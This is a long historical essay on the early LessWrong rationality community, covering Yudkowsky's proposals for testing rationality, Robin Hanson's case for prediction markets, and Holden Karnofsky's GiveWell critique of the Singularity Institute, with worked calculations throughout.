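One commenter on the post doubted that a lack of rationality was what held most people back. Even a stupid person can think of fifty ways to improve his life, such as quitting smoking or studying harder, and most of them would work if he did them. On this view the problem is akrasia, the philosophers' word for failing to do what you think best. A dojo might help with that too, since it makes people turn up and practise, but it would be teaching something quite different from Bayes' theorem.

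The picture lasted at least until October 2021, when a writer recalled "the sense that more is possible" in *Creating a truly formidable Art*, soon after meeting other people from CFAR's past to go over the previous decade.

### Psychotherapy as a warning

The philosopher Gillian Russell had written an essay on "epistemic viciousness", or bad habits of belief, in martial arts. Most students never get into a serious fight, so they can't check what they learn. They have to trust their teacher, who trusted an earlier teacher, and everyone treats the dojo and its old masters as slightly sacred. Yudkowsky thought a rationality school could go wrong in the same ways.

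His longest example was psychotherapy, for which *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* relied on *House of Cards*, a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Patients who saw a therapist got better faster than those who did nothing. But Yudkowsky reported that no school of therapy did measurably better than the others, that years of experience made no difference, and that patients did as well talking to a randomly chosen professor from another field. The schools kept multiplying anyway. Since hardly anyone was testing the techniques, a therapist could not become famous by proving that one worked, but could by founding a school with a good story about why its methods ought to work and students to repeat it.

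Some of these claims were too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* traces the claim about professors to a 1979 study by Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley. The patients were mostly depressed or anxious male undergraduates, and Strupp and Hadley had picked professors who were good at forming relationships, rather than picking at random. Strupp later wrote that the study showed at most that professors can be effective therapists "under special circumstances". There is also evidence that clinical experience can improve results. Readers told Yudkowsky that he was describing old-fashioned therapy and that cognitive behavioural therapy had done well in randomised trials. He added a note that he remembered hearing something similar.

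None of this shows that an untested school of rationality works. If anything, therapy improved where people ran trials. One commenter asked what evidence LessWrong would bind itself to in order to avoid ending up the same way, and was told that this was "the fairly heavy subtext". Yudkowsky returned to the problem in April in "Mandatory Secret Identities". He argued that a good student's main ambition shouldn't be to open another rationality dojo, and that students had to use their skills on something else. By his own account, the post "was not well-received".

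### Three levels of verification

On 15 March Yudkowsky proposed sorting tests of rationality into levels by what they are good for. *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* calls these levels reputational, experimental and organisational.

A martial arts master passes a reputational test by fighting the masters of other schools and not losing too often. Yudkowsky's example of such a test for a rationality teacher was running a hedge fund. Success in a real contest shows that the teacher isn't a complete fake, but not which of the teacher's methods helped or whether any would help a student.

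To find out which method of teaching rationality works better, you need an experiment. You randomly assign 100 students to one method and 100 to another, and give them all the same measurement afterwards. The measurement can be crude. Yudkowsky pointed out that research on happiness took off once psychologists found they could learn something by asking people how good they felt on a scale of 1 to 10. For rationality, you could ask Alpert and Raiffa's questions and count how often the right answer falls outside the range each student was 98% sure contained it.

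A noisy measurement can be good enough for comparing two methods and still be nearly useless for judging a person. Suppose one course raises scores by half a standard deviation more than the other, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. With 100 students on each course, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

so the gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand trials. But if you took one student from each course, the student from the better course would get the higher score only about 64% of the time (assuming that scores follow a bell curve). An employer could learn which course was better and still have little idea whom to hire.

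An organisational test has to work on individuals, even when they have a reason to cheat. Alpert and Raiffa's questions would fail because a student with 50 questions could give 49 ranges wide enough to be certain of containing the answer and one narrow enough to be certain of missing it, and would be scored as perfectly calibrated at 98%. Yudkowsky gave examples from ordinary life. Colleges use the SAT to choose students, so applicants study for the SAT. Colleges also award degrees to the students they teach, which gives them a reason not to fail anybody. A hedge fund can show 20% returns by selling puts, a kind of insurance against a fall in the market, and appear skilled until the market falls. He thought the people who teach a skill should never also certify it. An organisational test of rationality might therefore be a forecasting exam that outsiders set and mark, with a scoring rule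 that penalises vague answers.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to have a good test at any level. He asked readers to brainstorm, and to offer stupid ideas if they had no good ones. Two weeks later Anna Salamon asked what to put in a rationality questionnaire, a much more modest test than a five-year trial. *Rationality Verification*, a wiki page by Yudkowsky and Ravid last updated in 2021, still called how to test rationality possibly the largest single problem for anyone who wants to train it.

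### Why sceptical people fail to cooperate

Even a well-tested craft needs people who will work together to run it, and Yudkowsky had some experience of how hard that was. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* he described a fundraising appeal he had once written for "a nonprofit organization that may not be named", evidently the Singularity Institute. He sent it to mailing lists full of atheists, libertarians, programmers and science fiction fans. Almost at once people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the organisation's mission. Others suggested other sources of money but didn't offer to approach them.

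Other people were giving, and some sent warm private notes. One gave $111.11 and explained what each digit was for. But none of the donors said anything on the lists, so anyone who had given money came back the next day to find only arguments against giving. At the synagogue Yudkowsky attended as a child, members called out their pledges from their seats, and people with objections raised them at another time.

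Yudkowsky blamed a culture in which people show how clever they are by objecting. At a conference, nobody minds if the first person at the microphone complains that a graph uses a logarithmic scale. But if the first person said "I agree with everything you said in your talk", and the next praised a slide, you would want to leave. Yudkowsky thought that a group that listens only to disagreement also shuts out some honest opinions. He wanted lessons in agreeing as well as disagreeing, perhaps even days when everyone wore a uniform and applauded the speaker, though he knew this sounded like "an evil cult". He also thought his readers were ashamed of strong feelings, as though being rational meant being like Spock, when caring about things is consistent with probability theory.

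The critics on the mailing lists may have been right about the organisation. Yudkowsky raised this possibility and answered that people should have heard from both sides. That seems fair, but this is one story about one appeal, told by the man who wrote the appeal. The comparison also favours the synagogue, since its members were paying for something they used every week.

Other posts looked at why such people don't join things. In "Your Price for Joining", Yudkowsky imagined 50 people dividing a sum of money, each insisting on 20% of it, so that together they demand ten times what there is. He thought people do something similar when they refuse to help a new group until it fixes whatever annoys them. He advised them not to stay away over a fault they didn't think was worth the effort of fixing themselves.

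Yudkowsky admitted that churches were much better at mobilising people to help others. To get food and shelter to the victims of a tidal wave in Thailand, you would do far better to ask the Pope to mobilise the Catholics than Richard Dawkins to mobilise the atheists. He suspected that this had less to do with fear of hell than with meeting other believers in person and belonging to a group that expects everyone to take part, both of which unbelievers could copy. In "Church vs. Taskforce" he suggested that rationalists form groups around some useful job and deliberately design them to be good company. Churches also provide company, but that is not their official purpose.

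### How to give

Two of the posts dealt with charity. In "Money: The Unit of Caring", Yudkowsky argued that people who volunteer a few hours of unskilled work lose the benefits of specialisation. Suppose a lawyer who earns $200 an hour spends five hours serving soup for a charity. The charity could have hired someone to do that for perhaps $15 an hour, so her work was worth about $75. If she had spent those five hours practising law and donated the fees, the charity would have had $1,000, enough to pay for more than 66 hours of serving. She could also have given the charity five hours of legal work, if it needed any and she treated it like a paying client.

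The lawyer might object that she enjoys the soup kitchen and gets nothing from writing a cheque. "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" answers this objection. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings you get from helping, and "utilons" are imaginary units of the good you do. Yudkowsky thought wealthy donors usually tried to get both from the same gift, along with some status, and did badly on all three. He advised them to pursue each separately, in whatever way achieved it most efficiently. They could get fuzzies by helping somebody in person and watching them benefit, and impress their friends by giving to something glamorous, whether or not it was effective. He thought they should then spend most of the money wherever a cold calculation showed it would do the most good, without expecting to feel much.

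His readers took up the vocabulary. In the comments on *A Challenge for LessWrong*, one person objected to treating support for Amanda Knox as a test of rationality. Knox was an American student whom an Italian court convicted of murder and a higher court later cleared. The commenter was happy for people to call supporting her a good way of buying warm fuzzies, and added that rationality didn't require anyone to think the Singularity Institute was the best use of their money either.

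### Sharing the rationalists

On 29 March, in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky explained who was supposed to benefit from all this. Many causes gain when people reason better, he wrote, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see the point of them. He mentioned atheism and the legalisation of marijuana. His own cause was an extreme case. After years of getting nowhere, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". (Recursion is a programmer's word. He meant the detour through teaching that he later described to Baez.)

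Online copies of the post name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute here. The organisation took that name only in 2013, so someone edited the sentence after the post was published. The admission itself dates from April 2009 or earlier, because Yudkowsky's summary from that month includes it in almost the same words.

Yudkowsky proposed that the supporters of each cause spend some of their time teaching people to reason. They could all use the same material. An atheist and a campaigner against drug laws, for example, would each say a little about facing an unwelcome fact that undermines a tirade. Some of the people they taught would go on to work on something else, which Yudkowsky said was fine, even if they were his own students. In return, each cause would gain people whom the others had taught.

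A comment on the post gives a good reason for sharing the work. Many charities would raise more money if people were more sensitive to scope. But a charity that tried to teach its donors this would seem to be discussing people's lives in the cold language of cost-effectiveness, so no charity wants to be the first to try.

Under this bargain, supporters would have to "temporarily shut up" about their own cause and stop telling people in general discussion that it was the best one. Somebody about to become president of "a certain organization", probably the Singularity Institute, had noticed that it was having no success telling people "This is the best thing you can do." The X-Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for technical feats, did very well with rich donors by telling them "Here is a cool thing you can do." Yudkowsky thought that calling a cause the "best" added very little motivation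 and prompted people to demand much more proof. It could also spoil their satisfaction with what they had already given. Donors don't treat all their money as one pot, so hearing about another cause might lead them to give more in total.

If a group recruited rationalists from the shared pool but never told its own people about the other causes, the shared sites could stop mentioning that group. Robin Hanson replied that such an alliance of causes would succeed only if it could make its members look high-status.

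One of the Institute's supporters was relieved to read the post, because he had sometimes worried that Yudkowsky was blogging when he should have been working on the theory of Friendly AI. He had mostly kept quiet, and put the chance that he knew better than Yudkowsky at about −50 decibels, or odds of 1 to 100,000.

Another reader compared the rule of silence to telling atheists to keep quiet so as not to upset religious people who accept evolution. Somebody answered that the rule applied only in the common area, much as many online forums ban politics. A commenter on a later rerun of the post objected that if everyone agrees not to compare projects, those who break the agreement will gain, and so will bad projects, whose supporters have the most reason to suggest such an agreement.

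### Where this conflicts with ranking causes

Yudkowsky wanted people to learn to present their cause, in nearly all forums, as a cool project, and to keep claims about the highest return per dollar to a specialised subforum. Yet within days he was advising readers to spend most of their charitable money by calculation. Donors can follow both pieces of advice by calculating in private and being tolerant in public. But few can do the calculation alone, so they need someone to compare causes and tell them the results. GiveWell had been publishing its comparisons since 2007 for that reason.

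Yudkowsky couldn't avoid ranking causes himself. The post now gives teaching salsa dancing as an example of something too trivial to join the alliance. Readers' comments quote an earlier version that used finding warm homes for stray puppies instead. He had written that it was probably best to regard people with such a project as "trying to exploit bugs in human psychology for their personal gain". One reader replied that compassion for all living things was not a bug. Another, commenting after effective altruism got its name, praised the movement as a "stellar" example of the post's way of thinking, then defended the puppy project. The praise is a little odd, since effective altruists are best known for comparing causes openly.

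How much the silence costs depends on how much causes differ. Say donors split their money evenly among ten causes, and one of these does 100 times as much good per dollar as each of the others. For every $100 they give, they do

10 × 100 + 90 × 1 = 1,090

units of good, when they could have done 10,000 by giving everything to the best cause. Tolerance would have to bring in about nine times as much money to make up the difference. If the best cause is only twice as good as the others, the figures are 110 and 200, and it would have to bring in less than twice as much. Yudkowsky added that once a neglected cause attracts more money, each further dollar does less, so in time there might be no clear winner.

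In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that AI would decide whether the human race survived. By his own reckoning, he therefore gave up more by keeping quiet about it than an atheist or a drug reformer would by keeping quiet about their causes. But arguing for this view had won him few recruits.

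## Robin Hanson's case for institutions over individuals

In October 2008, nameandnature quoted to friends the stated purpose of the blog Overcoming Bias. The idea was that if we knew the common patterns of error, we might "work around them ourselves, or build social structures for smarter groups". Yudkowsky's posts about dojos and tests pursued the first approach. Robin Hanson, the economist who had started the blog, told LessWrong's readers in March 2009 that he cared more about the second.

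### An economist's blog

Several early contributors to Overcoming Bias shared Hanson's interest in prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast. Of the 21 listed in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Hanson, Justin Wolfers, Eric Zitzewitz, David Pennock and Chris Hibbert had all worked on these markets. Many of the others were academic philosophers, although two early readers were told in a reply on the blog that the theory of knowledge was not its main focus. Anyone could comment, but people who wanted to write posts had to send Hanson an essay first.

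Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put its name on the blog and later on LessWrong, but declined to endorse anything on either site. *"More Right" was too political*, a notice posted on the community site MetaFilter on 6 March 2009, introduced LessWrong simply as a project of the institute. An outsider that spring could easily have thought the two sites were a single project.

A painting at the top of Overcoming Bias showed Ulysses tied to his mast, listening to the Sirens. Hanson explained in a comment on *Overcoming Bias dot com*, a launch notice on the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, that the crew have plugged their ears against the "severely biased Siren Song". The painting suits his views rather well, because Ulysses arranges beforehand for other people to stop him acting on the song rather than practising resisting it himself.

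Hanson also had his own reason for putting bias first, which an August 2007 post on Econlib, an economics site, summarised. He argued that if you have a cause, other people probably disagree with you, at least about its importance, and that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think. You may well be wrong, so you should try to reduce that chance before committing yourself. He concluded that overcoming bias should be your first cause, whatever your second one is.

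The post's author rejected this, as did the economist Tyler Cowen, but added, "But we could be wrong." One problem with the argument is that it should also make you doubt the cause of overcoming bias, since most people don't see its importance. Still, while the Singularity Institute hoped that better reasoners would see that it was right about AI, Hanson wanted people to reason better because whatever they believed in was likely to be mistaken.

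### Consistent people and inconsistent groups

Years before the blog, Hanson asked in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* (2001) why anyone should be rational at all. The usual answer is that outsiders can exploit you if you aren't. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. You have a cup of tea, and I offer you juice in exchange for the tea and a penny. Then I offer coffee for the juice and a penny, and tea for the coffee and a penny. You accept each trade and end up with the tea you started with and three fewer pennies.

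Hanson pointed out that the same argument applies to groups. Three friends could rank the drinks like this:

- Ann: tea, coffee, juice
- Bob: coffee, juice, tea
- Cath: juice, tea, coffee

Three people can each have consistent preferences, yet when they vote, tea may beat coffee, coffee beat juice, and juice beat tea, each by two to one. The group can then lose money in the same way as a person with circular preferences. Hardly anyone worries about this. Hanson suggested that we may worry so much more about inconsistency in individuals because we evolved to treat apparent rationality as a sign of mental ability. If he was right, some of the appeal of becoming a rationalist was the chance to look clever.

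### "Rational Me or We?"

Hanson posted *Rational Me or We?* on LessWrong on 17 March 2009, four days after Yudkowsky's post about dojos. He wrote that martial arts are good training if you expect to be unarmed in a dark alley, but that most people do much better by living in a peaceful neighbourhood and paying somebody else to learn to fight. He made a similar point about survivalists, who train to keep themselves warm and fed in the worst conditions, while other people stay warm and fed by having a job and going to the shops.

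Hanson thought that discussions on LessWrong assumed a worst case in which you must work everything out for yourself, with a fixed amount of information and no reason to trust anyone. On this view, a good test of rationality is one you take alone. He was more interested in how people could "join together to believe truth". People could specialise in the topics they knew best and rely on a market's consensus for the rest. They also wouldn't all need to learn to spot every bias, because specialists could look for each one and correct it.

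He allowed one exception, which was plainly a dig at his co-blogger. Training like a martial artist might make sense for "isolated survivalist Einsteins" who had to stop "the coming robot rampage" single-handed. (One reader replied that Hanson had a very good point, but that explaining why would break the site's ban on mentioning AI.)

Hanson also claimed that it seemed easier to design institutions that find the truth than institutions that test how well one isolated person finds it. He had some reason to say so, because two weeks earlier he had asked LessWrong's readers for real ways to test their own rationality, and Yudkowsky had just admitted that he had no good test either.

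### How a market corrects a bias

Courts already work a little like this. Each lawyer argues only one side and hides its weaknesses, but a judge who hears both sides may still learn most of what matters. Prediction markets do something similar with money.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new product will be ready by 1 June. It creates a contract that pays $1 if the product is ready by then and nothing if it isn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to profit by buying the contract for less than 60 cents or selling it for more. The price therefore settles at roughly the traders' joint estimate of the chance.

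People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Say the team building the product is 80% sure of being on time and bids the contract's price up to 80 cents, but only 30% of similar projects have finished on time. Someone in accounts who has kept the records knows about this bias, though she knows nothing about the product. She can sell contracts for 80 cents that are worth 30 cents on average, and her selling pushes the price down towards 30 cents. This gives the managers a much better forecast, even if the team is as hopeful as before. If the team keeps making the same mistake, it will lose money to her and have less to bet with next time.

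This works badly if few people want to trade. The team might reasonably wonder why somebody in accounts is so keen to sell, and keep its money. That is why Hanson wrote of "subsidized" markets, in which a sponsor pays for the information. In his own design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, the sponsor announces a probability and anyone may change it. A person who moves it from p to q receives

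b × ln(q / p) if the event happens, or

b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't,

and pays if the result is negative. The number b sets the size of the stakes, and ln is the natural logarithm. Let b be $100 and let the sponsor start at 50%. The team moves the figure to 80%, and the woman in accounts moves it to 30%.

| | Product on time | Product late |
|---|---|---|
| Team (50% to 80%) | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
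| Accounts (80% to 30%) | −$98.08 | +$125.28 |
| Sponsor | +$51.08 | −$33.65 |

If the true chance is 30%, she can expect to make about $58 by moving the figure to 30%. She could expect about $50 if she stopped at 50%, and about $43 if she went down to 10%, so she does best by moving the figure to what she actually believes. The sponsor can't lose more than $69, and loses that much only if the final figure is completely right.

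Hanson had been promoting such markets since 1988. In an autobiographical note that Chris Masse copied to his blog in Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson*, he called them his best idea. He helped to design one of the first inside a company, in 1990, and from 2001 worked on the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon-funded project to forecast events in the Middle East. In 2003 senators denounced it as a way to bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it. (Hanson thought the denunciation had helped him get tenure, because his colleagues liked it.)

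Betting markets have limits that rewards can't remove. When the head of the betting exchange Intrade suggested that such markets could help prevent financial crises, Masse objected that a market only reflects what the best experts know, and is no use when nobody knows anything. A market also needs a question that will be settled while the bettors can still collect. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the danger that most worried Yudkowsky is one of the hardest to price. Hanson may have unintentionally conceded this problem when he joked about the robot rampage.

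### Smarter bricks

In the comments, Yudkowsky said that he was also very interested in group methods, but suspected that you could build "more interesting systems out of smarter bricks". He didn't think testing individuals was a separate problem, since anyone who can test a group can usually test a person. He also thought Hanson was relying on a civilisation that didn't exist yet, because the few prediction markets were isolated and people he called "outraged barbarians" had shut down the Policy Analysis Market.

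Hanson answered that Yudkowsky did sound like a survivalist, in a world of aliens with whom he couldn't profitably cooperate. Yudkowsky replied by supposing that the ideal institution needed a million supporters. Even if the most rational million of the world's roughly six billion people all joined, the least rational of them would be at about the 99.98th percentile, and he didn't think that was rational enough. He thought it would be better to start with institutions that could grow from a small group, or to train people who were already fairly good. A third commenter thought this too bleak. He compared the state of reasoning to public order in northern Europe in the 900s, when nearly everyone knew the rules and most people obeyed them to some extent.

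Another reader predicted that if Hanson took his criticisms of medicine to a hundred doctors, they would all sincerely say they wanted the truth and then dismiss what he told them. If he built an institution that confirmed his results, they would dismiss that too. The reader argued that doctors had to reason well enough to let such an institution work, even if they couldn't easily derive Bayes' theorem. Someone else asked why people who judged evidence poorly would judge institutions well, rather than choosing ones that merely looked impressive.

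Hanson's own experience supports part of this. In a post on Overcoming Bias on 2 March 2009, he had listed puzzles about what people choose. Investors prefer managed funds that lose money on average, and companies overwhelmingly prefer a heroic manager to a decision market, a market that estimates which option would turn out best. He wrote that most of his efforts to design institutions had this problem and that understanding it was "of the highest priority". He agreed that the demand was missing, but he blamed people's wish to associate with someone of high status. It isn't clear that lessons in probability would change that, since a manager could fully understand the market and still prefer to make the decision personally.

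Customers also found Hanson's scoring rule confusing. The forecasting company Crowdcast was using it when Leslie Fine joined in August 2008. In her first month she received an "astounding" number of messages asking her to explain prices and how to make money. Customers needed an easier market more than a course in reasoning, and the company replaced the rule with something simpler.

Some commenters doubted that specialists were enough for finding new ideas. One was willing to bet that a market of experts on evolution, five kinds of AI, quantum mechanics, human biases, ethics and logic would never have come up with Friendly AI as something to bet on. That seems right as far as it goes, since somebody has to think of a question before people can bet on it. But another reader mentioned Polymath, a project the mathematician Timothy Gowers had begun that winter to prove a theorem in public, with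 anyone free to contribute, which succeeded. Both sides could fairly claim that example, because Gowers and Terence Tao, another eminent mathematician, wrote much of the discussion, but by this reader's account many of the breakthroughs came from other people.

### The blogs separate

By then the two men were already starting to go their separate ways as bloggers. On 17 November 2008, in *Whither OB*, Yudkowsky asked readers about the future of Overcoming Bias, which had more than 250,000 page views a month. Both men planned to post less once they had finished their debate about AI. Yudkowsky saw three possibilities: find about seven people to write one good post a week each, open a community site, or close the blog and keep the archive. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered to pay for software.

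The status post of January 2009 still described a joint project, but in the comments Yudkowsky added that he, Hanson and Bostrom might separate the two sites again if readers didn't write good posts. When the beta version opened in late February, he said the three had revised some of the plans. By 5 March the only remaining connection was a list in each site's sidebar of the other's five latest posts, and Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias not to expect further regular summaries of LessWrong.

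Yudkowsky then moved his old posts to LessWrong as "seed content", and the old addresses forwarded to the new ones. Masse called this a purge. Hanson replied on Midas Oracle that only Yudkowsky had asked to have his posts moved, and that Yudkowsky had left to build a community with "fancy comment karma software". Some readers suspected that the software was an excuse. The two did want different things, but in public they attributed the split to time, software and the wish for a community, and they kept commenting on each other's posts. According to Overcoming Bias' *About*, Hanson wrote the blog alone for three years, took on Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman as co-bloggers in 2012, and made it a personal blog again in 2013.

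### Hanson on rationalists

Hanson was uneasy about rationalist groups before LessWrong opened. In late 2008 he warned readers about the deep pleasure of sharing with friends a belief that most people reject. "This feeling is EVIL," he wrote, and he told them to learn to be horrified by it. His colleague Bryan Caplan wondered, in Bet On It's *In Defense of Rationalist Clubs*, whether Hanson should therefore stop holding meetups for Overcoming Bias readers.

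In a June 2014 post called "Don't Be 'Rationalist'", Hanson advised people not to present themselves as rationalists. He wrote that almost nobody can force themselves to see every topic without bias. Each person has "a very limited budget of rationality" and should decide where to use it. This fits his 2009 argument, because people who can't be careful about everything have to rely on others for the rest.

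Scott Alexander, a prominent LessWrong writer, disagreed in the Slate Star Codex post *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014). He thought rationality was more like a habit. His aikido teacher had told him to move correctly even when opening a door, so that he would still do so when attacked. People who want to notice that they are dreaming practise by asking themselves the question all day while awake, because a dreamer isn't in a state to decide to ask it. Alexander thought bias was similar, because it weakens the ability you would need to notice it.

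A reader had already suggested to Hanson that rationality might grow with use, like muscle. Hanson answered that it could be like both muscle and money. You can invest money and have more later, but you still have a limited amount to spend. Alexander's habit might take very little time when it consists of noticing that you are confused. Finding out what is true usually takes longer, and one of Alexander's commenters pointed out that nobody has time to do that for every health claim they hear.

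## GiveWell's case that unusual rationality should show in results

In March 2009, Yudkowsky proposed ways of testing rationality teachers and gave running a hedge fund as an example of a real contest. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who had worked at a hedge fund, asked the Singularity Institute for similar real-world evidence between 2010 and 2012. He thought that if its people reasoned unusually well, they should have done things that outsiders would recognise as impressive. His assessment of the Institute is the best-documented one by an outsider from those years.

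### Shared values, June 2010

By 2010 several people had asked GiveWell what it thought of donating to the Institute. In *Singularity Summit*, a short GiveWell blog post of 29 June 2010, Karnofsky wrote that he knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Michael Vassar, the Institute's president.

He liked the people, many of whom thought critically about how to do as much good as possible and put that above other considerations, as GiveWell tried to do. He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Institute gave donors a strong opportunity to do good. He planned to attend its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and said he might change his mind in either direction.

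In August a commenter, Paul Crowley, asked how anyone who values total well-being could prefer even the best ordinary charity to one that slightly lowered existential risk. Another commenter, Ian Turner, replied that a charity trying to prevent the end of life might cause it instead.

Karnofsky agreed with Crowley's claim "if taken literally", and thought a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of money. But none of the many proposals he had discussed convinced him that it would help humanity survive more than everyday good works do by making people richer and more capable. It bothered him that the arguments for these proposals would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out. He preferred projects that were expected to show visible results fairly soon, because their supporters would find out if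 they were wrong. He also didn't want to fall for what he called "Pascal's Mugging".

### Pascal's Mugging

Yudkowsky had coined this name in 2007 for a puzzle about tiny probabilities and huge stakes. In a simplified version, a man stops you in the street and says that unless you give him $5, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people in another universe. You think there is only a one in 100 billion chance that he is telling the truth. But

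1/100,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 10

so on average your refusal would cost ten lives, and $5 looks like a bargain. If you decide that the chance is really much lower, he can name a bigger number. Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your money, but it is hard to say exactly where the calculation goes wrong.

Nick Beckstead, then a graduate student in philosophy, argued in the comments that a small probability isn't enough to make something a mugging. In some swing states, the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election is about 1 in 10 million, and nobody thinks that voters there are giving in to a mugger. He then imagined an effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point. On average it would cut the risk by

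1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

or one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that comes to seven lives, not counting anyone born later. Beckstead thought that one percentage point of existential risk mattered more than a good election result, so if it was reasonable to vote, it was reasonable to pay for this effort too. He found it plausible that one person's lifetime of well-chosen donations could achieve that much. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and very few work on existential risk.

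Karnofsky replied that he did not object to acting on small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He used "Pascal's Mugging" to mean a situation in which he had no sense of an event's probability, except that it seemed very unlikely. In such a situation, someone tells him a story with enormous stakes but "no serious empirical grounding", and he can't justify a probability low enough to let him refuse. He thought investing would still be foolish.

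Beckstead answered that you can know a probability is above some minimum without knowing what it is. He couldn't say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky would not set even a tiny minimum for the Institute's chance of success. He added that someone who put that chance above 0.01% would come to different conclusions.

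Taken literally, a probability below every possible minimum is zero, and it is strange to think that people working on a danger you consider real have no chance of preventing it. But Beckstead's minimums don't settle the question either, for the reason Turner had given. If the Institute has at least a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, it may also have at least a one in a billion chance of causing it, and a donor needs to know which chance is larger. Two years later Karnofsky argued that the Institute was more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

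### The February 2011 interview

Karnofsky then went to see the Institute's staff. He spoke mainly to Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and asked him to list everything the Institute was doing.

Much of the list had little to do with AI, according to Karnofsky's notes. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality, and Murray was about to run a "Rationality Bootcamp". Vassar wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would work out what research had established about subjects such as nutrition. The group would help the public and show that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world". Other staff were trying to publish in academic journals, and the visiting fellows were working on models of friendliness and on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Murray said the Institute had no immediate plans for more money.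 Its total spending was about $500,000, although a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

Karnofsky agreed with the Institute that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a friendly one, if somebody built it first, would be enormously beneficial. But his intuition was that the Institute's work wouldn't help bring about a friendly AI. He knew little about AI, so he gave this intuition little weight and relied more on people who ought to know more, who mostly ignored the Institute or disagreed with it for the same reasons he did.

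He therefore asked for achievements, meaning success at something many people have tried and few have managed. He suggested patents, commercial products and publications, preferably outside philosophy. He didn't think the Institute's mission required any of these, but he argued that if its staff had rare insights and unusual general rationality, they should be able to turn them into something impressive, and that trying would hold them accountable "to something other than your own intuitions".

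The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were trying to publish more. They gave two reasons for having so little to show. The first was that the Institute had changed direction several times. For instance, Yudkowsky had been designing a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but he decided it was the wrong problem. The second was that publishing useful ideas about AI could help somebody build an unfriendly AI first.

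Karnofsky wasn't persuaded by the second reason. He thought people with special insight into AI should be able to develop something in a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. Translation turned out to be a poor example, because in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a better way to translate. The Institute's caution was therefore reasonable, but it also meant outsiders could never check whether its staff had such insight.

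Some of the Institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that its work was worth funding even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. Neither he nor the Institute's staff relied on this argument. Karnofsky called it a Pascal's Mugging, and the staff replied that other people might use it on their behalf, but they did not use it themselves.

That December, a reader commenting on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) advised donors to look at the interview notes and said that having no plans for new money was not a good sign. The Institute's side replied that Murray's answers had represented its positions badly. Louie Helm, its director of development since September, said that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself and that calling this an interview with the Institute was a lie.

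Karnofsky replied that he had emailed Vassar to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had arranged for him to see Murray. He had then sent his notes to Murray, Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, and had included their corrections. Helm said he hadn't known this. So Murray may have described the Institute's plans poorly, but its president had chosen him to describe them, and two of its senior officers had a chance to correct his account.

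### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky posted his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), on LessWrong on 11 May, three days after the Institute announced the name of its new training organisation, CFAR. Beckstead and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had read drafts, and so had Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director. Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the Institute would probably do more for its mission than donating.

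About half of the post is about AI. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the Institute built what it believed to be a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought it much safer to build a "tool" than an "agent". A tool, like Google Maps, works out the best route and shows it to you, while an agent works out the best action and takes it. The Institute seemed to assume that any very capable AI would be an agent. He also thought that new technology would probably make the Institute's present theories irrelevant.

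The other half criticizes the Institute itself, and its most original complaint is about rationality. Karnofsky wrote that the Institute showed an "apparent poorly grounded belief" in its own superior general rationality. When he asked for evidence, people pointed him to the Sequences. He had read most of them, enjoyed them, and disagreed with very little. But he said they were about rationality and didn't demonstrate it, just as a series of enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player wouldn't show that the author could play.

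He quoted Yudkowsky's own warning not to define the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". He thought the best evidence of superior rationality would be successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, wealth or power. The Institute's staff and supporters didn't seem especially impressive in these ways, at least not as impressive as he would expect of people who proposed to train others.

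The basketball comparison works well against readers who admired Yudkowsky's essays and concluded that he must be right about AI. It is less fair as a criticism of the essays as teaching, because some good basketball coaches were mediocre players, and we judge coaches by whether their teams improve. But nobody had shown that the Institute's pupils improved, a gap Yudkowsky himself had complained about in 2009.

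Karnofsky expected overconfidence of this kind to do three sorts of harm, and thought he could already see them:

- **Too little self-doubt.** When people rejected its arguments, the Institute tended to conclude that they were less rational, when it could have improved the arguments or checked them again.
- **Too narrow a circle.** It hired and listened to people who already shared its assumptions.
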